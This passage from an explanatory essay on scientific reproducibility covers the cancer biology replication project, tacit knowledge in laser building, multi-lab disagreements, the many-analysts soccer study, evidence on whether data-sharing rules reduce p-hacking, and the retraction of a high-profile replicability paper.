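| Completed | 50 |

The descriptions of about half the experiments had fairly small gaps. For example, they might leave out catalog numbers for chemicals, or how densely the cells were growing when researchers added new DNA. The worst descriptions left out how many cancer cells to inject into each mouse or on which days to measure the result.

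The team therefore wrote to the original authors, and rated them as very or extremely helpful for 79 experiments. For another 78, the authors gave minimal help, refused, or never replied, and some questioned whether replication was worthwhile. Authors who got longer lists of questions were only slightly less helpful. Raff reproduced nearly all of the machine-learning papers whose authors replied, but almost none of those whose authors didn't.

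Information wasn't always enough, because 136 experiments required materials the team couldn't buy, such as a particular cell line or strain of mouse. The authors offered to share materials for 94 of these. In one case, they agreed to send a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that researchers use to put a gene into cells. After more than a year the two sides hadn't completed the legal paperwork, so the team remade the plasmid from scratch.

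Errington and colleagues also asked for the original data, mainly to work out how many animals or samples they needed. A common rule of thumb for 80 percent power is:

animals per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / expected difference)²

To detect that a drug shrinks tumors by 100 milligrams, a replicator needs about 16 mice per group if tumor weights have a standard deviation of 100 milligrams, and about 64 if it is 200 milligrams. The team found public data for only four experiments and got nothing for 131, so they often had to estimate averages and spreads by measuring the bars in published graphs. A table of averages, standard deviations and sample sizes would have solved this problem without the individual measurements.

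The project is the best evidence that replicators need far more detail about procedures than papers usually contain. Of the 193 experiments, 143 were stopped, though not all because of poor reporting. Some became too slow or expensive, and the team dropped some workable ones early to save money for others that were further along. The team also held itself to a high standard. A less careful laboratory could have filled every gap in the reported procedures with its own usual methods and gone ahead, as the team sometimes had to do. In the formal theory, filling gaps this way makes the new study less likely to be an exact replication of the old one.

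Even a full protocol often wasn't enough to repeat an experiment. Experts, often including the original authors, had reviewed every plan, yet 51 of the 76 experiments that began needed changes once work was under way. The team could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of them. One experiment required an added gene in at least 80 percent of the tumor cells. The team tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80 percent and eventually gave up.

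That failure left the original claim untested. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* reports that researchers began work on four papers but stopped without any experimental outcome. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* reports that the 50 completed experiments allowed 158 comparisons with original effects.

### Lasers that nobody could build from a paper

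Most of the information missing from the cancer papers could have been written down, but the sociologist Harry Collins argued that laboratories also depend on tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s he studied British laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that fires powerful infrared pulses. A Canadian defense laboratory had announced the device in 1970, and physicists could read published descriptions of it. Collins reported in 1974 that no laboratory he studied had built a working laser from written sources alone. The successful ones had all been in touch with someone who had built one, and some laboratories failed even with that help.

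The laser's builders couldn't have written down everything that mattered, because they didn't know all of it. The wire from the capacitor to the upper electrode had to be short, or the gas would spark instead of producing a beam. People who copied the layout of a working laser could end up with a short wire without realizing its length was important.

Collins later described a similar problem with sapphire. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after someone sets it ringing, and for about 20 years Western laboratories couldn't match their results. A group in Glasgow did so in 1999, after working in person with one of the Moscow physicists. One of his tricks was to grease the thread that held the crystal by running it over his skin.

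Collins studied a small number of laboratories and a new device. Once people knew that the length of the wire mattered, they could specify it in the instructions, and companies were soon selling finished TEA lasers to customers who had none of the builders' skill. So tacit knowledge can later become a written instruction or part of a machine. These cases also fit the rule that replicators need information about methods, since visiting another laboratory is a way of getting it. But they are a good reason to doubt that posting files will always be enough.

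### The experimenters' regress

The laser builders could tell when they had succeeded because a working TEA laser could vaporize concrete. Collins thought scientists have more trouble telling whether an experiment was run properly when they disagree about what it should find.

Collins's main example was Joseph Weber, an American physicist who reported in 1969 that he had used large aluminum bars to detect gravitational waves, the ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory. Other groups built their own bars and found nothing. To tell whether those bars were good enough, physicists had to know whether there were waves to detect, but to find that out they needed a good detector. Collins called this circle the *experimenters' regress*. He concluded that experimental results alone could not break it, and that physicists turned against Weber partly for social reasons, such as how much they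 trusted particular people.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied in 1994 that the critics had good scientific reasons for rejecting Weber's results. They had sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, and their method of analysis detected these pulses better than Weber's did. The groups had also exchanged data and programs, and one critic found a programming error that had created false signals. Weber had also reported simultaneous signals from two detectors when the recordings were about four hours apart, because he had mistaken the time zone one laboratory used.

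Collins answered that artificial pulses might not affect a bar in the same way as real waves. That is possible, but physicists can investigate that specific doubt, and Weber's analysis would still be mistaken. The regress shows that a failed replication can't force everyone to agree, but it doesn't rule out a rational way to settle the dispute. Shared data helped settle this one, although nobody had needed Weber's data to build another detector.

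Other fields can calibrate their experiments too. A laboratory that repeats the memory study could have some students read the word list once and others twice. If its test detects the benefit of reading twice but no benefit from walking, critics will find it harder to argue that the laboratory can't measure memory.

### Willing laboratories that still disagreed

Laboratories can share every detail they think matters and still get different results. The National Academies describe two groups studying cells from human breast tissue with what they believed was the same protocol. Hines and colleagues reported in 2014 that the groups' results kept differing until researchers from both did the experiment side by side. One group stirred the cells gently, while the other shook them more vigorously. Both methods were common, so nobody had thought to mention them.

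The problem didn't involve any special skill. A single phrase in the protocol would have prevented it, but the researchers had no reason to think the phrase was worth including until they compared their work in person. *Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* reports similar trouble with tissue from mice. Several fast published methods for breaking up the tissue released very few cells of one important type, while a slow overnight method worked reliably. The researchers concluded only that the fast methods were hard to use without "every bit of details from the original authors," not that the methods were wrong.

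Some laboratories had found that resveratrol, a compound in red wine, greatly extended the lives of a tiny species of worm, but others couldn't repeat the result. In 2013 Gordon Lithgow, Monica Driscoll and Patrick Phillips began comparing their own laboratories. According to the National Academies, worms lived a full day longer if the technician handled them gently. One laboratory also counted a worm's age from when the egg was laid, and another from when it hatched. The researchers needed more than a year to align their procedures. In a news release from the Buck Institute, Driscoll credited the improvement to documenting "in unprecedented detail everything we do in the lab."

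Some of the variation remained because some batches of worms lived longer than others even when everyone followed the same steps. When Lithgow, Driscoll, Phillips and their colleagues tested 22 strains of worm in 2017, results from the three laboratories agreed well overall, but individual trials were much less consistent. Better documentation can't remove that kind of variation, so researchers have to test more worms.

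In *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays*, Niepel, Hafner and colleagues (2019) compared how five American research centers measured the effects of eight cancer drugs on one line of human breast cells. Every center received identical cells, drugs and growth supplements, along with a detailed protocol. When the centers first estimated the dose of each drug that halves the cells' growth rate, their results differed by up to 200-fold.

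One center then ran controlled experiments to find out why. Genetic differences between batches of cells had little effect, though the researchers had expected them to matter. They found that one of the centers had used a popular chemical test instead of counting the living cells under a microscope as instructed. The test measures ATP, a molecule that cells use for energy. Less ATP usually means fewer living cells, but some drugs change how much ATP each cell contains. On a scale from −1 to 1, the two methods differed by 0.61 in the maximum effect of the drug etoposide but by only 0.03 for neratinib, so someone who tried the substitution only with neratinib would have thought it harmless.

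Another center had followed the instructions to count cells, but its software counted dead cells as living. The researchers could see this in the processed images. The original data helped here because the centers could run the experiment without one another's images but needed them to find the mistake.

By the end, the differences between centers were much smaller, and 90 percent of the dose estimates had a standard error of no more than about 2.5-fold. At the center that had investigated the problem, a new technician with no experience of such experiments got about the same results as a colleague had two years earlier. Niepel and colleagues conclude that researchers can make such an experiment reproducible if they keep working at it. But this took five cooperating centers several years, and someone who has only the paper can't expect the same attention.

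### Open data without a stated model

A team can also have all the data without knowing what the original researchers concluded from them, or why. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues showed this in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018). They gave 29 teams the same records of soccer players and referees and asked whether dark-skinned players are more likely than light-skinned players to get red cards.

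The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.31 means the odds of a red card were 31 percent higher for players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of additional variables, such as a player's position or league. Even teams with similar models could disagree. Buzbas and colleagues point out two teams that both used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, with two additional variables, but got confidence intervals that did not overlap.

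An invented example shows how one data file can support different answers. Suppose referees send off 10 percent of defenders and 5 percent of other players each season, whatever their skin tone. Defenders make up 800 of the 1,000 dark-skinned players and 200 of the 1,000 light-skinned players, so referees send off 90 dark-skinned players and 60 light-skinned ones. An analyst who compares these totals gets an odds ratio of about 1.55, while one who compares defenders only with defenders, and other players only with other players, gets exactly 1.

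Neither analyst made an arithmetic mistake. The totals show whether dark-skinned players get more red cards, while the comparison within positions comes closer to showing whether referees treat similar players differently. The file doesn't show which of these the researchers wanted to know. If they publish the file and the question but not the model, someone with next season's records won't know which comparison to repeat.

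The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl similarly argued in 2021 that the red card study's question was ambiguous and that the teams had answered different versions of it, so the spread in results exaggerated how much careful analysts disagree. This is a fair objection to treating the study as proof that data analysis is arbitrary. It also strengthens the case for stating the model, since the 29 teams read a one-sentence question differently.

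SCORE's reanalyses of 100 studies provide a broader test. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, only 34 percent of the estimates fell within the narrow margin of 0.05 standardized units on either side of the original. A standardized unit is one standard deviation of the scores, which would be about four words in the memory study, so a reanalysis would have to come within a fifth of a word of the published gain of two words. According to the Center for Open Science, 57 percent of estimates fell within a range four times as wide, which would be about 0.8 words in either direction.

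The analysts agreed more about conclusions. They reached the original one in 74 percent of the reanalyses and the opposite in 2 percent. In the rest, they found no effect or couldn't tell. How much a replicator needs to know about the model therefore depends on what counts as the result. Many reasonable models will probably show that walking helps memory, but a replicator trying to reproduce a gain of two words needs to know much more about how the psychologist calculated it.

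A published model can still be bad. If the psychologist's result appears only under her own analysis, another laboratory that copies the analysis may reproduce the result for the wrong reason. But if the laboratory knows her model, it can run both her analysis and a better one on the new data, and find out whether a different answer comes from the new students or the new method.

### Divers, memory and a television crew

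Buzbas and colleagues use a dispute about memory to show why background knowledge is hard to communicate. In 1975, Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley had divers learn word lists on land or underwater and later recall them in either place. Divers who learned on land remembered about 13.5 of 36 words on land and 8.6 underwater. Those who learned underwater remembered 11.4 words there and 8.4 on land. The experiment became a textbook example of *context-dependent memory*, the idea that people remember better in the place where they learned.

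Jaap Murre repeated the experiment and reported in 2021 that divers did not recall words better in the place where they had learned them. Either the original result or the new one might have been a fluke. A crew was also filming the replication for a television program, which could have distracted the divers or made both places feel alike.

The psychologist Ira Hyman suggested another explanation, that a place is a useful memory cue only if it is distinctive, for example because people learn different lists in different places. He also noted that the effect appears when people recall words unaided but not when they only have to recognize them. Buzbas and colleagues accept that Murre's changes to the design made the effect unlikely to appear, and doubt that his experiment was a meaningful test.

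That conclusion seems too confident. Murre's summary describes a test of recall, so the difference between recall and recognition doesn't obviously explain his result. Distinctiveness might, but someone would have to vary it and see whether the effect appears and disappears. The case does show that a failed replication is hard to interpret when people disagree about which conditions matter. Godden and Baddeley's original scores wouldn't settle that disagreement. A fuller description of their procedure would help only if it included the features that turned out to matter, and in 1975 they may not have known which those were.

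### When a hidden difference is only an excuse

Two studies always differ in some way, so anyone who wants to protect a result can blame a failed replication on the technician's hands, the television crew or the weather. If every failure can be explained this way, no replication can count against a claim.

In the cancer project, Errington and colleagues saw how easily this happens. They planned to repeat a test of whether certain drugs kill cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. They couldn't get all the original cell lines, so they proposed others from the same disease. Reviewers approved the plan without questioning the substitution. When the results showed no significant effect, reviewers argued that the different cell lines might explain this. They also objected to the timing of one experiment, although it was identical to the original, and wanted the team to call the result "inconclusive."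 The team refused.

The reviewers' explanation could still be right. But the best time to raise a difference is before anyone knows the result, which is why the project had reviewers approve each plan in advance. Critics who think of a difference afterward can still propose a test of it. The breast tissue researchers found that they had been mixing their samples differently, and other laboratories can test whether this matters by stirring one sample, shaking another, and comparing them.

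Such an explanation also narrows the original claim. If walking helps memory only when the room is quiet and the experimenter is friendly, the psychologist can no longer claim that walking helps memory in general. A defender who keeps adding conditions may save the original result but make it almost useless.

A failed replication is still evidence against an effect even if the two studies might have differed in some unknown way. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the memory effect is real, and another laboratory then fails to find it in a study with 95 percent power. If she is sure that the laboratory copied everything important, her confidence in the effect should fall to about 5 percent. If she thinks there was a 50 percent chance that some unknown difference would hide a real effect, it should still fall to about 34 percent.

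More failures help only if the laboratories differ from one another. If five laboratories fail, and each had a separate 50 percent chance of missing something important, her confidence should fall to about 4 percent. But if all five worked from the same incomplete description and would all have missed the same thing, it should fall only to about 33 percent, barely lower than after one failure.

Many Labs 5, a 2020 project by Charles Ebersole and colleagues, tested whether flawed protocols explained failed replications. The researchers chose ten psychology replications whose designs the original authors had criticized in advance, nine of which had failed to find a significant effect. They revised each protocol, had experts review it, and ran the old and new versions in several laboratories. If flawed protocols had hidden real effects, the revised versions should have produced clearly larger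 effects. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

Better communication with experts made almost no difference for these ten effects. But ten studies are too few to rule out hidden differences elsewhere, and a crucial detail may be easier to overlook when working with living cells than when giving people a questionnaire.

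## Does requiring openness make results more reproducible?

According to the formal argument, posting a study's files after it is finished can't change how often its result would recur. But a rule requiring openness might change how researchers work if they know about it in advance. If the psychologist knows that strangers will be able to open her spreadsheet, she may check it for typing errors and be less willing to keep adjusting the analysis until the gain becomes significant. Requiring openness could therefore raise the share of published results that recur, even though openness is neither necessary nor sufficient for any one of them to do so.

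Brodeur, Cook and Neisser (2022), in *P-Hacking, Data Type and Data-Sharing Policy*, compare this idea to the economics of crime. Researchers who *p-hack* (manipulate or selectively report results to reach statistical significance) may get more publications but risk getting caught, and a sharing rule raises that risk. The rule could also discourage p-hacking if authors take it as a sign that a journal's editors will accept papers that find no effect.

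The deterrent is probably weak. Hardly anyone re-examines most papers, and the risk of being caught deters authors only if they believe they would suffer for it. The files also have to contain the evidence. If the psychologist tried six memory tests and posts only the scores from the one that worked, nobody can see the other five. In their 2026 audit of economics and political science papers, Brodeur and colleagues found that nearly all authors had posted cleaned data and analysis code, but only about 30 percent had also posted the raw data and the code that cleaned them.

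When people say that sharing requirements work, they may mean that more authors share their data, that more papers pass an audit, that papers show fewer signs of selective reporting, or that more results recur in new studies. A requirement could easily increase data sharing without making more results recur.

### Whether authors share their data

Sharing rules get authors to share more. The psychology journal *Cognition* began requiring open data in 2015. *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* (Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues, 2018) compared articles from before and after the change using an interrupted time series, which tests whether an outcome changes by more than its earlier trend would predict. The proportion of articles stating that their data were available rose from 25 percent (104 of 417) to 78 percent (136 of 174).

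Some of those statements led to files that were missing, incomplete or impossible to understand. Hardwicke and colleagues' figures imply that the share of all articles with data that looked reusable rose from about 6 percent to about 49 percent. That is a large improvement, but it comes from one journal. Neve and Rousselet also point out in *The Evolution of Data Sharing Practices in the Psychological Literature* that the study covered no more than 25 months after the policy began.

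In economics, Brodeur, Cook and Neisser found that almost no articles had data or code on a journal's website in the year before the journal began requiring them. Three to five years afterward, about 60 percent had complete data and code, and about 20 percent had neither. Many authors had exemptions, often because they used confidential government records, but only about half of those who didn't fully share their data gave a reason.

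Enforcement seems to help. In the 12 economics and political science journals that Brodeur and colleagues examined, the share of papers with a folder of files rose from 59 percent in 2014 to nearly 90 percent by 2021. At journals that appointed a data editor to check the files, much of the improvement came within a year. Psychology as a whole has moved more slowly, with only a moderate rise in transparency from 2017 to 2022 (Hardwicke and colleagues, 2024).

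### Whether more papers pass an audit

Hardwicke and colleagues also audited 35 of the *Cognition* articles with reusable data. They could reproduce all the numbers they checked in 22 articles, though they needed the authors' help for half of these. In the other 13, at least one number was off by more than 10 percent even with the authors' help. None of the errors clearly undermined a paper's conclusions. Since so few of the earlier articles had usable data, the audit can't show whether the policy made authors more accurate.

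*Management Science*, a business journal that began requiring data and code in 2019, allows a more direct comparison. Miloš Fišar and colleagues reported in 2024 that more than 700 reviewers had tried to reproduce the results of nearly 500 of its articles. Before the rule, only 12 percent of authors volunteered their files, and reviewers could reproduce all or most of the results in 55 percent of those articles, or about 7 percent of all articles. Under the rule, they could do so for 68 percent of all articles, and for more than 95 percent of those whose data and software they could get.

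Most of that increase came from greater access to files. But the rise from 55 to 95 percent among papers with accessible files suggests that authors also prepared their files better when they had to submit them. It doesn't show that they made fewer mistakes in the research itself.

The 2026 audit by Brodeur and colleagues suggests what a strict rule can achieve. They recruited teams to check 110 papers from 2022 and 2023 in leading journals that require data and code. About 85 percent passed, and the rest had incomplete files, code that wouldn't run, or results that didn't match. Pass rates were much lower in earlier economics audits. In SCORE, they were also relatively high in economics and political science, where many journals require data.

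Brodeur and colleagues say their figure may be an upper bound, because these journals are unusually strict and the sample wasn't random. The teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, including some whose files reproduced the published numbers exactly. In the worst cases, authors duplicated observations on a large scale or mislabeled the main treatment variable. Many of the other errors did not affect the conclusions. The teams probably missed some errors, since they often had no raw data. So authors made mistakes even when they knew that their code would be public and that the journal would probably run it.

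In the teams' robustness checks, 72 percent of significant estimates held up. The rate was 78 percent when a team changed how it measured the main explanatory variable, but only 45 percent when it changed how it measured the outcome. More experienced teams found lower robustness, so the overall rate might have been lower if experienced teams had checked every paper. The median estimate was 99 percent of its published size. Because the audit included no papers from journals without sharing rules, it can't show what effect the rules had.

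### Whether selective reporting declines

Economists have looked for signs of p-hacking before and after journals adopted sharing rules, and have reached different answers. Askarov, Doucouliagos and colleagues (2023), in *The Significance of Data-Sharing Policy*, studied 20,121 estimates from 24 journals. They used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in journals that adopted a rule with the change over the same period in journals that did not. Reported statistical significance fell substantially after journals adopted a rule. They also found suggestive evidence that *excess* significance fell. Excess significance is a better sign of selective reporting because it counts only the significant results beyond the number expected without selective reporting.

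Brodeur, Cook and Neisser collected 38,876 test statistics from 1,106 articles published between 2002 and 2020 and found no clear effect of data sharing on p-hacking. Their main method was a *caliper test*, which compares the number of results just above the threshold for significance with the number just below it. Without p-hacking or a preference for publishing significant results, the two counts should be about equal in a narrow enough band. There were more results just above the threshold than just below it, whether or not researchers shared their data. The 95 percent confidence interval does not rule out that sharing data on a journal's website reduces p-hacking by up to 7.8 percent.

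Authors who share may differ from those who don't, so Brodeur, Cook and Neisser also looked only at the differences in sharing that resulted from the journals' rules. They again found no effect. This method works only if a rule affects significance through sharing alone, and they acknowledge that it might also change which papers authors submit. Another of their tests gave weak evidence of less publication bias after a journal adopted a rule. Results that only just reached significance had been about 1.5 times as likely to be published as very strong ones, and that ratio fell to about 1.1. But non-significant results also became less likely to be published.

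Both groups of researchers could be right. Suppose a journal publishes 100 results, of which 60 are significant. Twelve results fall just above the significance threshold and 8 just below it. After adopting an openness rule, the journal publishes another 100 results, with ten more clear null results and ten fewer very strong ones. The share of significant results falls from 60 to 50 percent, which is the kind of drop Askarov and colleagues might have found. But the counts near the threshold are still 12 and 8, so a caliper test shows no change. The two studies also covered different journals and articles. Brodeur, Cook and Neisser included only articles that used one of four methods for measuring cause and effect, such as randomized trials.

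Sharing rules may make published results look less impressive overall, but they don't seem to have stopped authors from nudging weak results past the significance threshold. The papers in the 2026 audit came from journals with mandatory sharing, yet the number of published results still jumped just past that threshold. The teams' reanalyses showed no such jump.

These studies mostly measured how well openness deters authors when hardly anyone checks their papers. In 2020, checking a paper took a person days of work. Cheap AI agents could make authors more worried about getting caught, but someone would have to direct the agents to try alternative analyses, because re-running the original analysis would simply reproduce a p-hacked result.

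Rules that act directly on selective reporting seem to have larger effects. In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish it before anyone knows the result. Anne Scheel and colleagues reported in 2021 that 96 percent of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of registered reports. The gap may be partly because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas or for replications. But researchers have much less reason to hide a null result when a journal has already agreed to publish the study. If they only have to post their data, they still need to get the paper accepted.

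### Whether more results recur

There is much less evidence from new data. In the 2026 audit, a few teams added records that the original authors had not used, such as a more recent wave of the same survey. With new data, 87 percent of 370 significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. In SCORE, 55 percent of claims replicated.

This comparison doesn't show that sharing rules caused the difference. Nearly all of the 370 estimates were from economics, and many could have come from the same few papers. The teams chose which papers to extend and which data to add, and a later wave of the same survey is an easier test than a new study. SCORE's papers were also older.

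*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to show that better practices make results more replicable. Four laboratories spent six years making discoveries and repeating one another's. Their leaders included Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, one of the *Data Colada* bloggers who exposed the invented mileages. From pilot studies, the laboratories picked 16 findings. The laboratory that made each finding tested it again with a large sample, a *preregistered* plan (filed publicly in advance) and openly shared materials, and the other laboratories repeated the test.

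The laboratories reported that 86 percent of the replications succeeded. When one laboratory tried to replicate another's finding, the effect was on average 97 percent as large as in the original laboratory's own test. The Center for Open Science wrote at the time that effects in earlier projects had shrunk to about half their original size, and that the new paper suggested the reforms were "on the right track." It also acknowledged that the laboratories had combined the practices in a "kitchen sink" approach, so nobody could tell how much each one had helped.

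Berna Devezer, one of the researchers behind the formal argument, and Joseph Bak-Coleman objected that the paper could not show that the practices had helped. In an early version of their critique, quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), they argued that an observational study could not support a causal claim. The study had no comparison laboratories working without these practices.

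Large samples alone could have produced much of the success. If a walk really adds one word, a repeat of the memory study has about a 19 percent chance of detecting the gain with 80 students and more than a 99 percent chance with 1,500, whether or not anyone shares the data.

Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024) compared the paper with the project's public records. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they reported that replicability was not the project's original outcome of interest. The laboratories had planned to test whether effects decline simply because scientists keep investigating them. The paper they criticized also stated that its analyses of replicability were preregistered, but they weren't.

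*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024 after investigating for more than seven months. Jessica Hullman (2024) quotes the reasons from the journal's notice in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The paper had misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test and wrongly described the key measures and analyses as preregistered. The authors had also chosen outcome measures with knowledge of the data and not fully reported their data and analyses.

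Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the investigation, was most troubled by the pilot studies. The paper was inconsistent about whether the "original discoveries" were the pilot results or the later confirmatory tests. Suppose laboratories get 20 promising pilot results, confirm 10 of them in larger studies, and replicate nine of those. Their replication rate is 90 percent if the original discoveries are the confirmed results, but 45 percent if they are the pilot results. Hullman found preregistrations for only a handful of the pilots, although the paper claimed that the pilots had been preregistered.

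Hill (2024) reports in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* that the authors responded, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors." They posted plans for a new version that would examine the pilot phase. In the comments on Hullman's post, one reader thought their statement still disputed some of the objections. One of the two critics replied that the paper had obscured the project's original purpose, which made this more than an "embarrassing mistake." The critic added that anyone willing to sort through the project's public files could verify that account.

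The retraction removes what looked like the best evidence that the practices help, but it doesn't show that they don't help or that the 16 findings were false. It also casts some doubt on whether openness deters misleading reporting, since some of the most prominent advocates of openness posted their records and still published a misleading account of them. But the open records helped outsiders find the problem, as in the canvassing and insurance cases.

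Hullman ended up doubting that such practices do much for weak research. Andrew Gelman, the statistician who runs the blog, mostly agreed, but argued that the practices make it harder to get apparently strong results from bad studies, which should discourage people from running such studies. His argument is plausible, but the retracted paper failed to establish the same causal claim.

### Careful researchers and strict journals

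Comparing open and closed papers can't settle the matter either, because researchers usually decide for themselves whether to share. Suppose that 70 percent of careful researchers' results recur and 30 percent of careless researchers' results do, and that sharing has no effect on either. If careful researchers are more likely to share, 200 papers might look like this:

| | Shared | Not shared |
|---|---|---|
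| Careful researchers | 80 papers, 56 recur | 20 papers, 14 recur |
| Careless researchers | 20 papers, 6 recur | 80 papers, 24 recur |
| Share that recur | 62% | 38% |

If a rule then forced everyone to share, 100 of the 200 results would recur, the same number as before. The same problem affects Gundersen's comparison of AI papers with and without code.

Brodeur, Cook and Neisser found that economists who posted files on their own websites reported slightly fewer results just above the significance threshold. Controlling for factors such as the economists' experience and institutions made the difference smaller and no longer statistically significant.

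Comparisons between journals can reflect differences other than their sharing rules. Papers with complete files were more likely to come from the top five economics journals, which differ from the rest in many other ways. A rule can also drive some authors away. Suppose a journal publishes 100 careful papers, whose results all recur, and 100 careless papers, whose results do not. If half of the careless authors submit elsewhere because of a new rule, the share of the journal's results that recur rises from 50 to about 67 percent, but the careless papers have only moved to other journals.

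### A trial of the rule itself

A randomized trial could avoid most of these problems. A research funder could run it better than a journal, because a funder can announce the rule before a study begins, when it can still deter bad research practices. The funder could randomly assign new projects to three groups. The first would have no sharing requirement, the second would have to post everything, including raw data and abandoned measures, and the third would have to do the same and expect an audit. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the threat of an audit makes results more reproducible than sharing alone does.

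Other laboratories would then repeat a main finding from each project with new data, without knowing which group it came from. They would need to use the same sample size and definition of success for every group. They would also have to follow every project, including those that led to no publication. Otherwise, a rule that merely discouraged people from publishing could look like an improvement. The funder should also count how many positive findings each group produced, since researchers could raise their success rate by testing only safe ideas.

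The trial would be expensive because it would need many replications. If half of results replicate without a sharing rule, detecting a rise to 60 percent with 80 percent power would take nearly 390 replications in each group. Detecting a rise to 55 percent would take about 1,560 in each. SCORE replicated findings from 164 papers. If a sharing rule had covered a randomly chosen half of them, SCORE could have reliably detected only a difference of at least about 22 percentage points.

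A cheaper option is to study rules that journals have already adopted. Researchers could replicate random samples of papers from just before and just after each change, and compare the trend with that in journals that didn't change their rules. This is Askarov and colleagues' design, with replication in new data as the outcome. It would be weaker than a trial, because authors could still switch journals, and a journal that starts requiring authors to share data may also start asking for larger samples in the same year.
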